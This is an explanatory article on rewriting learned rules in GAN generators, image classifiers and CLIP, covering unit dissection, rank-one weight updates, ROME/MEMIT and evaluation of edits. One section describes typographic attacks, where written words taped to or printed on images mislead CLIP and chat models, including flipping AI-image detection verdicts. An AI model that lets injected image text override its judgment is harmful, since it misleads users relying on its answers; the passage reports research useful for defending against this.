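# Rewriting learned rules in image generators, image classifiers and CLIP

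## What it means to edit a vision model

Editing a vision model means directly changing its learned weights, or switching off some of its parts, so that it treats one visual concept differently. The concept might be a kind of object, a background or a written word. Unlike retouching a photograph, editing a model changes how it handles every image involving that concept, including new ones. Researchers began doing this around 2020 with generative adversarial networks, which generate images. They later edited classifiers, which label images, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text.

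An edit usually starts from a few examples, sometimes just one. Its value therefore depends on how well the change generalizes to other images and how much else in the network it disrupts.

### Three kinds of model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make that distinction harder. After training, editors work only on the generator.

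The generator's input is the latent code, a short list of random numbers. If the weights stay the same, a given code yields essentially the same image every time, so any difference between its images before and after an edit is caused by the edit. The generator turns the code into an image through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers, one grid per unit. Each number is the strength of that unit's response at one place in the image. A middle layer may have 512 units, so each place has a list of 512 numbers, called its feature vector. The next layer is convolutional, meaning that it multiplies these vectors by the same small set of weights at every place, so a change to those weights can affect every part of every image.

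A convolutional classifier runs the other way, from image to label. Its early layers respond to edges and colors and its later layers to larger patterns, and the feature grids shrink with depth. The last layer turns the final features into one score for each class in a list fixed in advance. The list for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes.

CLIP has no fixed list. It consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet, so that an image and its own caption end up close to each other in a shared embedding space and mismatched pairs end up far apart. That makes zero-shot classification possible, which is labeling without any training on the classes in question. The user writes down the candidate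 labels ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a bird"), the text encoder embeds each one, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the label with the highest cosine similarity to the picture wins:

$$\cos(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $x$ is the image embedding and $t$ the text embedding. An early trial in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* got 87.37% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, right in this way.

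### Rules, and why retraining is a roundabout way to change them

In this field, a rule is a regular dependence that a network has learned. For example, a generator of church images could learn that towers end in domes, and a classifier could learn that a road suggests a car. Training, rather than a programmer, encodes these rules in the network's weights because they hold in the training images.

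In the usual example, nearly every cow in a classifier's training photographs stands in a pasture. The score for "cow" then depends partly on grass, so the classifier labels cows in pastures correctly but gets a cow on a beach wrong. Grass has a spurious association with the label, meaning that it appeared with the label in training but does not determine it. Ordinary testing will probably miss this fault because test photographs tend to come from the same source as the training ones, and so also show cows in pastures.

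Further training on photographs of cows on sand, snow and tarmac may not remove a classifier's dependence on grass. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on the labeled images and does not specifically target that dependence. The network may stop relying on grass, learn to treat sand and snow as additional signs of a cow, or memorize the new photographs, and any of these lowers the training error. The weights that change are also used to recognize other classes.

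For some edits, there is no data to collect. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, one of the edits Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) made to a church generator has treetops growing out of towers, a scene that no photo archive contains. They considered adjusting all the weights to reproduce a few hand-made target images, with a penalty for changing anything else. With so many weights free to change, the generator quickly overfitted, matching the new examples without applying the change to other images. Their own method changes the weights of only one layer, and only along directions determined by the examples (in the simplest case, a rank-one update).

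### Finding the units that draw an object

That work built on *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which searched generators of realistic scenes, such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms, for units that correspond to objects.

In the first of two stages, a separate segmentation network marks which pixels of a generated image show a tree, a table, a door and so on. The researchers enlarge one unit's feature map to the size of the image and make a mask of the places where its value exceeds a threshold. They then compare this mask with the pixels marked as, for example, "table". The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers, computed over many images. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in color, material, viewpoint and clutter. It was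 one of 31 units, out of 512 in that layer, that matched tables or parts of tables.

A match of this kind is only a correlation. In the second stage the researchers therefore intervene. They force a set of units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed value typical of the object (insertion), let the remaining layers finish the picture, and count the object's pixels. The average causal effect of the set is

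$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{object present after insertion}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{object present after ablation}]$$

averaged over images and places, and scaled so that rare and common objects are comparable. Since objects tend to depend on several units at once, the search has to cover sets, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. So they gave each unit a dial between 0 and 1, tuned all the dials together for the largest effect, with a penalty that kept the set small, and ranked the units by the result.

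Switching off 20 units in a conference-room generator removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as the conference-room tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is harder to remove when the training images rarely show the scene without it, as with chairs in conference rooms. Insertion also had limits. Setting the same 20 door units to the same values produced doors whose size and style suited each building, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

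The clearest measurements come from removing flaws. Picking out by eye 20 of 512 units that went with visible artifacts took about ten minutes. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random control. However, the faulty units were highly active on the test images, so the gain applies to the generator's worst images rather than its average one.

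This was encouraging for editing, because a change to a few units, chosen once, worked across any number of images. But switching units off doesn't control what replaces the object, and paintings sometimes appeared where windows had been. A rule also links one thing to another, such as a type of tower to the top it is given, and changing that link requires changing the model's weights.

### The iPod note

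Researchers soon found a rule in CLIP that needed changing. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described units in its image encoder that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". The team exploited this by taping paper reading "iPod" to an apple. CLIP labeled the apple an iPod, with more confidence than it had shown in the right answer, Gizmodo reported. This is called a typographic attack, and OpenAI said it requires "no more technology than pen and paper".

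*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also measured the effect of printed words on a larger scale, by placing a word at eight fixed spots on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Printing "trash" made the model classify 95.4% of them as waste containers while altering under 8% of the pixels. Other words were less effective; "meow" led to a Siamese cat label 46.5% of the time.

Later models can still be misled by writing in an image, to varying degrees. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which a handwritten note with an unrelated word sits beside an object, then made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on average when the writing was visible. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from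 99.22% to 33.85%, so it chose the word on the note about two times in three. Large chat models did better, with Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 99.31% to 91.13% and GPT-4o from 99.48% to 96.82%. Models with the same CLIP architecture scored from 68% to 92% on the photographs with visible writing, depending on their training data, as one would expect of a learned rule.

Text printed on an image can still mislead recent chat models. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether a picture was real or AI-generated and printed the wrong answer on it. This flipped 32.92% of GPT-5.4's correct "real" verdicts and 45.16% of its correct "fake" ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 60.95% and 37.16%. Printing two random words instead flipped fewer than 9% in every case. But this task is harder than naming an object. Without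 a printed label, both models recognized fewer than half of the fakes, so they had relatively little visual evidence to weigh against the printed word.

Misleading text in a picture lowers accuracy mostly through its meaning. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two open models on 600 picture-and-question pairs and measured 88.92% accuracy on clean pictures and 57.08% on pictures with misleading text. Changing how the text looked, such as by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy only to 64.64%, while changing or deleting the words raised it to 86.57%.

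Defenses for CLIP include training the model further and switching off the internal parts that pass along information about written words. Either edit has to be selective, because a model that ignored all text would no longer be fooled by the iPod note but also couldn't read street signs.

### Generalization and collateral change

The generalization of an edit is how far the change also holds on images, classes or styles that were not used to make it. If someone edits the cow classifier with one photograph of a cow on a beach, the closest test is other cows on other beaches. Cows on snow differ more from the original photograph, and sheep on beaches differ even more. Collateral change is any change in behavior that the edit was not meant to cause. For example, the classifier might now miss tractors in fields.

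An edit can easily avoid collateral change or generalize if it doesn't have to do both. An edit that does nothing causes no collateral change, and one that makes the classifier label every image "cow" generalizes to cows on beaches. The two figures are therefore of little use unless they are reported together.

For classifiers and CLIP, researchers usually measure collateral change as accuracy lost on ordinary images. This average can hide a large loss in a single class. If there are 1,000 classes of equal size and an edit lowers accuracy on just one of them by 60 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points.

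A generator has no right answers to lose, so researchers compare its images from the same latent codes before and after the edit. Subtracting pixel from pixel works poorly, because shifting a brick wall by a hair's breadth changes a great many pixels and no viewer would notice. The common substitute is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It relies on the finding that the internal features of a trained network match human judgments of similarity far better than older formulas do. Both images go through such a network, and the score adds up how much their features differ:

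$$D(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat F^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat F^{\,l}_{0,hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat F^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the feature vector of the first image at layer $l$ and place $(h,w)$, scaled to length one, and $\hat F^{\,l}_{0,hw}$ is its counterpart from the second image. The weights $w_l$ make some channels count more than others; the metric's designers fitted them to people's judgments of which images look alike. The metric averages the squared differences over the $H_l \times W_l$ places of each layer, then sums the averages over layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the version that takes five layers from VGG16, a classifier often used for this. Identical images score 0, and the score rises as images look less alike.

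LPIPS counts intended and unintended differences alike, so to measure an edit's side effects with it, one has to mask out the region the edit was supposed to change and score the rest. Because LPIPS averages over image locations, the score barely changes if a door covering a fiftieth of the picture disappears.

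## How one association stored in a layer can be rewritten

Bau and colleagues treated one layer of the generator as a table of associations. To change a rule, such as the one that puts domes on towers, they derived a formula that overwrites one entry and changes the others as little as possible.

They measured how much an edit changes by comparing that layer's output features, rather than the finished images, before and after the edit. Even an edit limited to one layer can leave more than a million weights free to change, so they restricted it further with an idea from the early 1970s.

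### A matrix as a memory

At each location in an image, a layer receives a feature vector $k$, called the key. Ignoring some later steps in the layer, it multiplies the key by its weight matrix $W$ to give the value, $v = Wk$. In a trained generator, locations with nearly the same key tend to show similar things, even in different images. The value at a location determines the shapes that the remaining layers generate around it.

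Two papers from 1972 describe a matrix of this kind as a memory. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modeled two groups of neurons, with each connection changing in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs by adding up one small matrix per pair, each equal to the value as a column times the key as a row:

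$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by one of the stored keys, $k_j$, gives

$$Wk_j = v_j\,(k_j^{\top}k_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i^{\top}k_j)$$

If the keys have length one and are mutually perpendicular, the second part is zero and the memory returns exactly $v_j$. Otherwise the result also contains some of the other values, which Kohonen called crosstalk. At most 512 keys of 512 numbers each can be mutually perpendicular. A generator's layer has to handle far more keys, since every place in every image supplies one.

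Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, found a better way to build the matrix. Their version recalls every value exactly as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. When there are too many keys for that, it gives the best compromise, the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

$$W_0=\arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2$$

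If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, then the solution $W_0$ satisfies the normal equation $W_0KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$. $KK^{\top}$ is the second-moment matrix $C$. Its diagonal shows how heavily the stored keys use each input feature, and its other entries show which features occur together.

Training a generator doesn't involve solving this equation, but the theory still applies if an editor sets $V$ to the values the layer currently returns, so that $V=W_0K$. The existing weights then fit exactly, and keeping the error small keeps the layer's behavior close to what it is now.

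### Inserting one new pair

Suppose the key $k_*$ stands for the top of a tower and the editor wants it to produce a new value $v_*$. The new matrix $W_1$ has to meet that demand exactly, and among all the matrices that do, it should have the smallest error on the stored pairs:

$$\min_{W_1}\ \tfrac12\lVert W_1K-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_*=v_*$$

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which carried the same update to language models under the name ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), write out the solution in full. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimizing something under a constraint. Here the multiplier is a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each output feature. Setting the derivative with respect to $W_1$ to zero gives

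$$W_1KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the normal equation for the old weights removes $VK^{\top}$ and leaves $(W_1-W_0)\,C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, yields the update:

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Substituting this into $W_1k_*=v_*$ gives $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change is one column times one row, so it is a rank-one update. For each key, it adds a multiple of the column, $\Lambda$, to the output. The row, $d=C^{-1}k_*$, determines that multiple.

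The row $d$ does not depend on $v_*$, so an editor replacing domes uses the same $d$ whether the replacement is a spire or a tree. The editor can also compute $C$ once and reuse it for every later edit of that layer. The editing program shown in Bau (2020), a set of conference slides, has a separate "rule selector" and "goal selector", which matches the separation between $d$ and $v_*$.

Writing $\Delta=v_*-W_0k_*$ for the requested change, the effect on any other key $k$ is

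$$W_1k-W_0k=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\;\Delta$$

So every key's output changes by some fraction of $\Delta$. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone, and it can also be negative or larger than 1. The squared change, summed over all the stored keys, is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$, the smallest sum possible for any matrix that gives the edited key its new output.

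### A worked example

Take a layer with two input features and one output number. The first feature marks stone, which is everywhere in pictures of churches, and the second marks a curved outline, which is rare. The memory holds the key $(1,0)$, plain stone, nine times and the key $(0,1)$, a curve without stone, once. Adding up each key times its own transpose gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

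The editor wants to change the output for a curved stone roof, $k_*=(1,1)$, by an amount $\Delta$. Here $C^{-1}k_*=(\tfrac19,\,1)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*=\tfrac19+1=\tfrac{10}{9}$, so the row to add to the weights is $\tfrac{9}{10}\Delta\,(\tfrac19,\,1)=(0.1\Delta,\;0.9\Delta)$. The two entries add up to $\Delta$ for the curved stone roof, as required.

A simpler idea would be to push the weights along $k_*$ itself, adding $(0.5\Delta,\,0.5\Delta)$. This also gives the curved stone roof its full change, but it disturbs the stored keys much more:

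| Update | Change for (1,0), which occurs 9 times | Change for (0,1), which occurs once | Summed squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $C^{-1}k_*$ | $0.1\Delta$ | $0.9\Delta$ | $9(0.01)\Delta^2+0.81\Delta^2=0.9\Delta^2$ |
| Along $k_*$ | $0.5\Delta$ | $0.5\Delta$ | $9(0.25)\Delta^2+0.25\Delta^2=2.5\Delta^2$ |

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the change from the feature that many keys use to the one that few keys use. As a result, plain walls hardly change, while a curve without stone, such as an arch of leaves, gets nine tenths of the edit.

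That 0.9 is generalization if the editor wanted to change all curved roofs, including wooden ones, but collateral change if the editor wanted to change only stone domes. The formula does not distinguish the two cases. It does not favor generalization either, because it counts every change to a stored key as an error, even a change to another dome. Other domes change only because their keys resemble $k_*$. *TANSAR* (2026), which builds an editable matrix memory for a language model, attributes both generalization and collateral change to correlation between keys. An edit reaches rephrased versions of a fact because their keys are similar, and it damages other facts for the same reason.

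In this example, collateral change is unavoidable when the edit targets the common key $(1,0)$ itself. All nine copies then have to move by the full $\Delta$, so the total squared change is $9\Delta^2$.

An editor can also drop the exact demand and treat the new pair as one more pair to fit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this version, from a successor to ROME called MEMIT. For new keys $K_1$ and values $V_1$, the least-squares solution is

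$$W_1=W_0+(V_1-W_0K_1)K_1^{\top}(C+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

In the example, the output for $(1,1)$ would then move only $\tfrac{10}{19}$ of the way, about 53%, because the update also limits changes to the outputs for the ten stored keys. MEMIT makes up the shortfall by editing several layers in turn and recomputing the remaining change after each one.

### From a matrix to a real layer

In a generator's convolutional layer, however, the weights are not a plain matrix, and the output is not simply $Wk$.

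The first difference is how the weights are arranged. For example, a layer that turns 512 features into 256 with a 3×3 kernel has a 256×512×3×3 array of weights, and each input place influences a 3×3 block of output places. Bau and colleagues rearrange that array into a matrix with 512 columns and 256×3×3 = 2,304 rows, without changing any of the numbers. A key is still the 512 features at one place. A value becomes a tile of 3×3 places with 256 features each, and the layer's output is the sum of all the overlapping tiles. The matrix has 1,179,648 weights, but once the row $d$ is fixed, only the 2,304 entries of $\Lambda$ remain to be chosen.

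The second difference is that a layer contains steps that are not linear. A generator such as StyleGAN2, the main one in these experiments, adds biases, sets negative numbers to zero or near it, normalizes, and rescales features according to the latent code. With all of this included, the layer computes some function $f(k;W)$, and the closed formula for $\Lambda$ no longer applies. Bau and colleagues keep the row from the linear theory and search for the column by gradient descent, changing it a little at a time to reduce the remaining error:

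$$\Lambda_1=\arg\min_{\Lambda}\lVert v_*-f(k_*;\,W_0+\Lambda d^{\top})\rVert$$

They keep the row because it concerns only the input side of the matrix, and the nonlinear steps come afterwards. If $d^{\top}k=0$ for some key, then $W_1k=W_0k$, so any later step that acts on that vector alone gives the same result as before. Steps that depend on more than one key, such as normalization, can still let changes at other keys affect the output for this one. The nonlinear steps do make the sum of squares a less accurate measure of how much the layer's output changes, because a small change in $Wk$ may vanish when the layer sets negative numbers to zero, or may switch a feature from off to on.

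Real edits also involve many keys at once. In the editing program, a user copies an object from one generated image and pastes it into another, for example putting a rider's helmet on a horse's head. The program shrinks the pasted region to the layer's resolution. The copied features at the layer's output become the target values $V_*$, and the features entering the layer where the object was pasted become the keys $K_*$. If the region covers $S$ places, there are $S$ keys, each with its own direction $d_i=C^{-1}k_{*i}$. The updated weights are $W_0+\Lambda_SD_S^{\top}$, where the columns of $D_S$ are these directions and $\Lambda_S$ also has $S$ columns, so the change has rank at most $S$.

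In practice, Bau and colleagues do not search for $\Lambda_S$ directly. They let gradient descent change the whole weight matrix, and every ten steps they project the result back onto the allowed directions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same directions as $D_S$, the projection is

$$W\leftarrow W_0+(W-W_0)\,QQ^{\top}$$

which keeps the part of the change that lies along the allowed directions and discards everything else. The main edits took 2,001 steps, with a last projection at the end. Through the editing program, a change takes about eight seconds on one graphics card.

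Direct search disturbed the images more than projection in all three edits compared, even though both procedures end with a matrix of the same restricted form. In the edit that turned domes into spires, for instance, the LPIPS difference outside the domes was 0.10 with direct search and 0.02 with projection. The low collateral change with projection therefore comes partly from the restriction on direction and partly from how the search runs. A likely explanation is that many different columns $\Lambda$ reduce the error on the pasted example about equally well, and the two searches arrive at columns of different size.

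### Reducing several examples to one direction

Pasting a helmet onto one horse's head gives keys that also reflect details peculiar to that image, such as the light or the color of the coat. To filter these out, the user selects the same kind of place in a handful of other images. Bau and colleagues call these selections the context. The program then has to find the one direction that best represents what all the keys, perhaps dozens of them, have in common.

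Choosing the direction in which the selected keys are largest overall can go wrong when some feature is large in nearly every image. In the earlier two-feature layer, with $C=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$, suppose the user selects the keys $(3,2)$ and $(-3,2)$. They have the same value for the second feature and opposite values for the first. Their squared entries add up to 18 for the first feature and 8 for the second, so the direction of largest size is $(1,0)$, the feature on which the keys differ.

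Whitening corrects for this by first multiplying every key by $C^{-1/2}$, which rescales the space so that the stored keys have the same spread in every direction. In the example, this divides the first feature by 3. The selected keys become $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, and the sums of squares become 2 and 8, so the direction with the largest sum is now $(0,1)$, the feature the keys share.

In general, the program takes the whitened context keys $K'=C^{-1/2}K$, finds the eigenvectors of $K'K'^{\top}$ with the largest eigenvalues, and collects them in a matrix $Q_S$. It then returns to the original coordinates:

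$$D_S=C^{-1/2}Q_S$$

Bau and colleagues justify this as compression. They model ordinary keys as Gaussian with covariance $C$. The information needed to describe a key then grows with $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, so unusual keys take more information to describe than typical ones. The directions in $Q_S$ preserve as much of this information about the user's selection as possible. With a single context key, the recipe gives $C^{-1}k_*$ up to scale, so it generalizes the earlier formula.

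*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) brought the method to classifiers, but writes the step in a different order. Its formula takes the top eigenvector of the selected keys first, then multiplies it by $C^{-1}$. The two orders agree for one key, but for the pair $(3,2)$ and $(-3,2)$, the paper's order keeps the direction $(1,0)$ and so targets the wrong feature. How often this matters in a real network depends on how closely the selected keys resemble each other.

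Using several context images helped in generators. In an edit meant to turn domes into trees, a direction from a single image converted 39.72% of the dome pixels, compared with 48.65% for the full selection. The user can also allow more than one direction. The researchers used a rank-one change for trees and a rank-ten change for spires.

The same reasoning applies to the older technique of switching off units. If one assumes that the keys' features are uncorrelated and that each direction must be a single unit, the best units are those with the highest ratio of squared activity in the selected places to their usual variance. Bau and colleagues used this ratio to choose which units to switch off when they compared the two methods. Without the single-unit restriction, an edit can target a concept that the network spreads over many units.

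### How far the guarantee reaches

For a purely linear layer, the update provably minimizes the total change to the stored keys, but a small total can still include a large change to a few of them. In the worked example, the edit with the smallest total changed the rare key $(0,1)$ by $0.9\Delta$, while the cruder edit changed it by only $0.5\Delta$. Minimizing the total protects common keys partly by allowing larger changes to rare ones. The only limit the theory gives on the change to a single stored key is the whole sum, and it gives no limit for a key missing from the sample.

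The fraction that determines how far each key moves has been measured mainly in language models. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed it between pairs of facts in six model families, including GPT-2 and Llama-3. In every layer of every model they examined, most pairs had values close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a few pairs interfered strongly. Facts were better separated in larger models.

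In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the same fraction as a limit on generalization. The fraction has to be high for every key that should change, so that the edit generalizes, and low for every other key, to avoid collateral change. These requirements conflicted in Llama-2. Rephrasing the subject of a fact usually cut the similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key, while the unrelated subjects "Michael Jordan" and "Kobe Bryant" overlapped. A larger $\Delta$ can compensate for low similarity, but it disturbs everything else proportionally more.

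For generators, the evidence that keys are well organized is visual. Bau and colleagues show the places whose keys best match a chosen key, and these places look alike across images. An edit would miss places that look alike but have distant keys, and this display cannot reveal them.

The disturbances from repeated edits add up. The matrix $C$ usually stays as it was before the first edit, so it doesn't include the pairs inserted since. In the two-feature layer, a second edit that moves the key $(0,1)$ by some amount would also move the curved stone roof by the same amount, undoing the first edit in part or in full. Hu and colleagues derived this effect in general and found that earlier edits are disturbed more than later ones. ROME and MEMIT seriously damage a language model after dozens or hundreds of edits in a row.

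The formula also requires $C$ to have an inverse, which it lacks if the sampled keys never use some direction. Suppose the key $(0,1)$ had never occurred, so that $C=\mathrm{diag}(9,0)$, and the editor still wants to change $(1,1)$. One common repair adds a tiny number to the diagonal. This sends the update almost entirely along the unused second feature, so plain stone barely changes. Another uses the pseudoinverse, which ignores unused directions. This sends the update along the first feature, so plain stone changes by the full $\Delta$ in all nine of its occurrences.

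Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that, in image classifiers, when the new key lies outside the span of the stored ones, the update cannot fully separate it from them and so disrupts what the model has learned. The example suggests that this depends on the repair. With the first repair, the stored keys are safe, and the images at risk are those that use the second feature but were missing from the sample. Either way, the practical lesson is to estimate $C$ from inputs as varied as the ones the edited model will meet, including some that contain the concept in question.

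### Choosing the layer

Treating a layer as a memory assumes that each location can be looked up independently. But a convolutional layer also combines neighboring locations, since its 3×3 tiles overlap. If a tile's meaning depended heavily on the tiles around it, rewriting the value for one key would give unpredictable results.

Bau and colleagues tested this layer by layer. They took a patch of a layer's features, set the features everywhere else to zero, and ran the remaining layers to generate the patch. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare many such patches with patches of the same size cut from complete images. A low distance means a patch looks much the same with or without its surroundings.

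The test favored layers 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2, and layer 4 and all later layers in Progressive GAN, an earlier generator. The StyleGAN2 numbers refer to feature maps. The first map is a fixed input, so map 6 is the output of the fifth convolution. The researchers edited the seventh of 14 convolutions for churches and the ninth of 17 for faces, both within the favored range.

The test narrows the choice of layer by showing which layers have fairly independent patches, but it doesn't show which one holds the rule an editor wants to change. For one edit to a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues tried every layer and kept layer 6, where a rank-one change came closest to the target.

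The choice of layer matters at least as much in classifiers. Yang and colleagues repaired the same kind of fault at different layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and the results varied widely. They found no layer that was always best. Their method therefore estimates, for each fault, how much a small step along $C^{-1}k_*$ in each layer would shrink the gap between the model's outputs on a faulty image and on a cleaned copy. It edits the layer with the largest estimate, then repeats the estimates before the next edit, because the first repair may have changed which layer is best to edit.

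## Changing objects, watermarks and reflections in an image generator

After choosing a layer, the user still needs to give the formula a key and a new value, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A person couldn't enter these by hand, so the editing program that Bau and colleagues built computes them from places the user marks on generated images. The group tested it mainly on generators of churches and faces, and adapted the procedure to reverse a rule about light in pictures of kitchens.

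### Copy, paste and context

To put hats on horses, for example, the user finds a rider in a helmet among the generated pictures, selects the helmet with a brush ("copy") and places it on a horse's head in another image ("paste"). The user then marks the heads of four horses as "context", and the program reduces these four selections to the single direction $d$ along which it may change the weights.

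In the conference talk *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau (2020) described the direction as the rule and the pasted example as the goal. The heads, not the hat, therefore determine where other images will change.

One edit turned children's eyebrows into bushy mustaches. The edited generator changed both eyebrows, not just one, which *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) attributes to the choice of context examples. The user can mark places that should change, but none of the three steps marks places that should stay the same. For those, the user has to rely on the matrix $C$.

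After the hat edit, the generator drew hats on horses of various shapes and sizes, in different poses and settings. According to Bau and colleagues, the training photographs include no horses in hats and the original generator never drew one. If so, the edit produced a new kind of picture rather than making a rare one more common, although it is hard to be sure that none of the 2 million training photographs shows a horse in a hat.

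The published examples are the twelve images, out of 1,000 generated at random, whose features best matched the context direction. The edit should work best on these images. Bau and colleagues did not report how many horses got hats, so it is unknown how often a hat is missing or misplaced on horses that match less well.

They presented several other edits in the same way:

- Horses got longer tails, and the color and shape of the tail varied to suit each horse. A likely reason is that the edit changes a middle layer, while the later layers still add color and texture according to the latent code.
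- Trees no longer stood in front of buildings, but the generator could still draw trees beside them. This took a rank-ten change.
- Glasses disappeared from faces after a rank-three change, though some faces kept the side arms, or the distortion that the lenses had caused.

All of these edits reuse or remove something the generator can already draw. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) therefore describe the method as one for copy-and-paste changes, and they developed a different method for changing shapes.

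### Smiles, spires and treetops

Bau and colleagues measured the results of three edits on 10,000 generated images each. In the face generator, they replaced closed lips with an open-mouthed smile. In the church generator, one edit replaced domes with pointed spires and another replaced them with trees.

A classifier counted the smiling faces. For the churches, a segmentation network labeled every pixel before and after the edit, and the score was the share of dome pixels relabeled as "building" (for spires) or "tree". LPIPS measured how much the rest of the picture changed, with the mouth or the domes masked out.

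"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" compares its method with three others. The first edits the same layer using the same pasted example, but lets the weights change in any direction. The second fine-tunes all 30 million weights of the generator to reproduce the example, with a penalty for changing other images. The third leaves the generator unchanged and edits its output. An alignment algorithm called Neural Best-Buddies finds matching points in two images, and a program uses them to warp the pasted object into position and copy its pixels into each new picture.

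| Method | Smiling faces | LPIPS outside mouth | Dome to spire | LPIPS outside domes | Dome to tree | LPIPS outside domes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting along chosen directions | 84.37% | 0.04 | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Same layer, any direction | 90.94% | 0.30 | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.78% | 0.40 | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Copying aligned pixels | 94.81% | 0.32 | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 |
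| No edit | 78.37% | – | – | – | – | – |

Rewriting had the smallest side effects in all three edits, often by a factor of ten, but it did not always make the intended change well. It produced the fewest smiles of the four methods. It raised the share of smiling faces by 6 points, a little over a quarter of the 21.63% that were not smiling before the edit, while copying pixels achieved about three quarters. The score may understate the edit's effect, because if the classifier counts any kind of smile, the score would not reflect a closed-mouth smile that became an open one.

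With the domes, rewriting changed the most pixels and disturbed the rest of the image least. The 92.03% may overstate how well rewriting turned domes into spires, because the segmentation network only had to recognize a building. A dome that turned into a flat roof would have counted as a success.

The tree edit turned just under half of the dome pixels into tree, only slightly more than copying did. Some of the shortfall may come from the shape of trees, since former dome pixels where sky shows through the branches don't count as tree. Even so, the edit was far from complete, though trees on towers were one of the project's main demonstrations.

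The comparison with the unrestricted edit of the same layer is the most informative because it tests the method's central idea. Without the restriction, the smile edit was stronger but did much more damage, and the dome edits were weaker and also did more damage. So the restriction does not always reduce damage by making the edit weaker.

The difference could be partly due to the two methods using different information. The context images enter the calculation only through the direction $d$, so a search that can use any direction doesn't use them. But Bau and colleagues also tried a direction taken from a single image. That version still changed 90.14% of the dome pixels in the spire edit, with an LPIPS of 0.04. For trees, it changed about as many as the unrestricted edit, with an LPIPS of 0.03 instead of 0.45. Most of the reduction in unintended change therefore comes from restricting the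 direction.

The gap between rewriting and fine-tuning is less certain, because the researchers ran fine-tuning for 2,001 steps at one learning rate in all the experiments, and other settings might have done better. All the tests also used truncation, a standard technique that pulls each latent code toward the average (here by half) so the generator produces cleaner, more typical images. The edits may behave differently on unusual faces and churches.

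### How realistic the edited images looked

Bau and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of images and asked which looked more realistic. Each comparison used 500 pairs, and two workers judged each pair. With 1,000 judgments, a result within about three percentage points of 50% could easily be chance.

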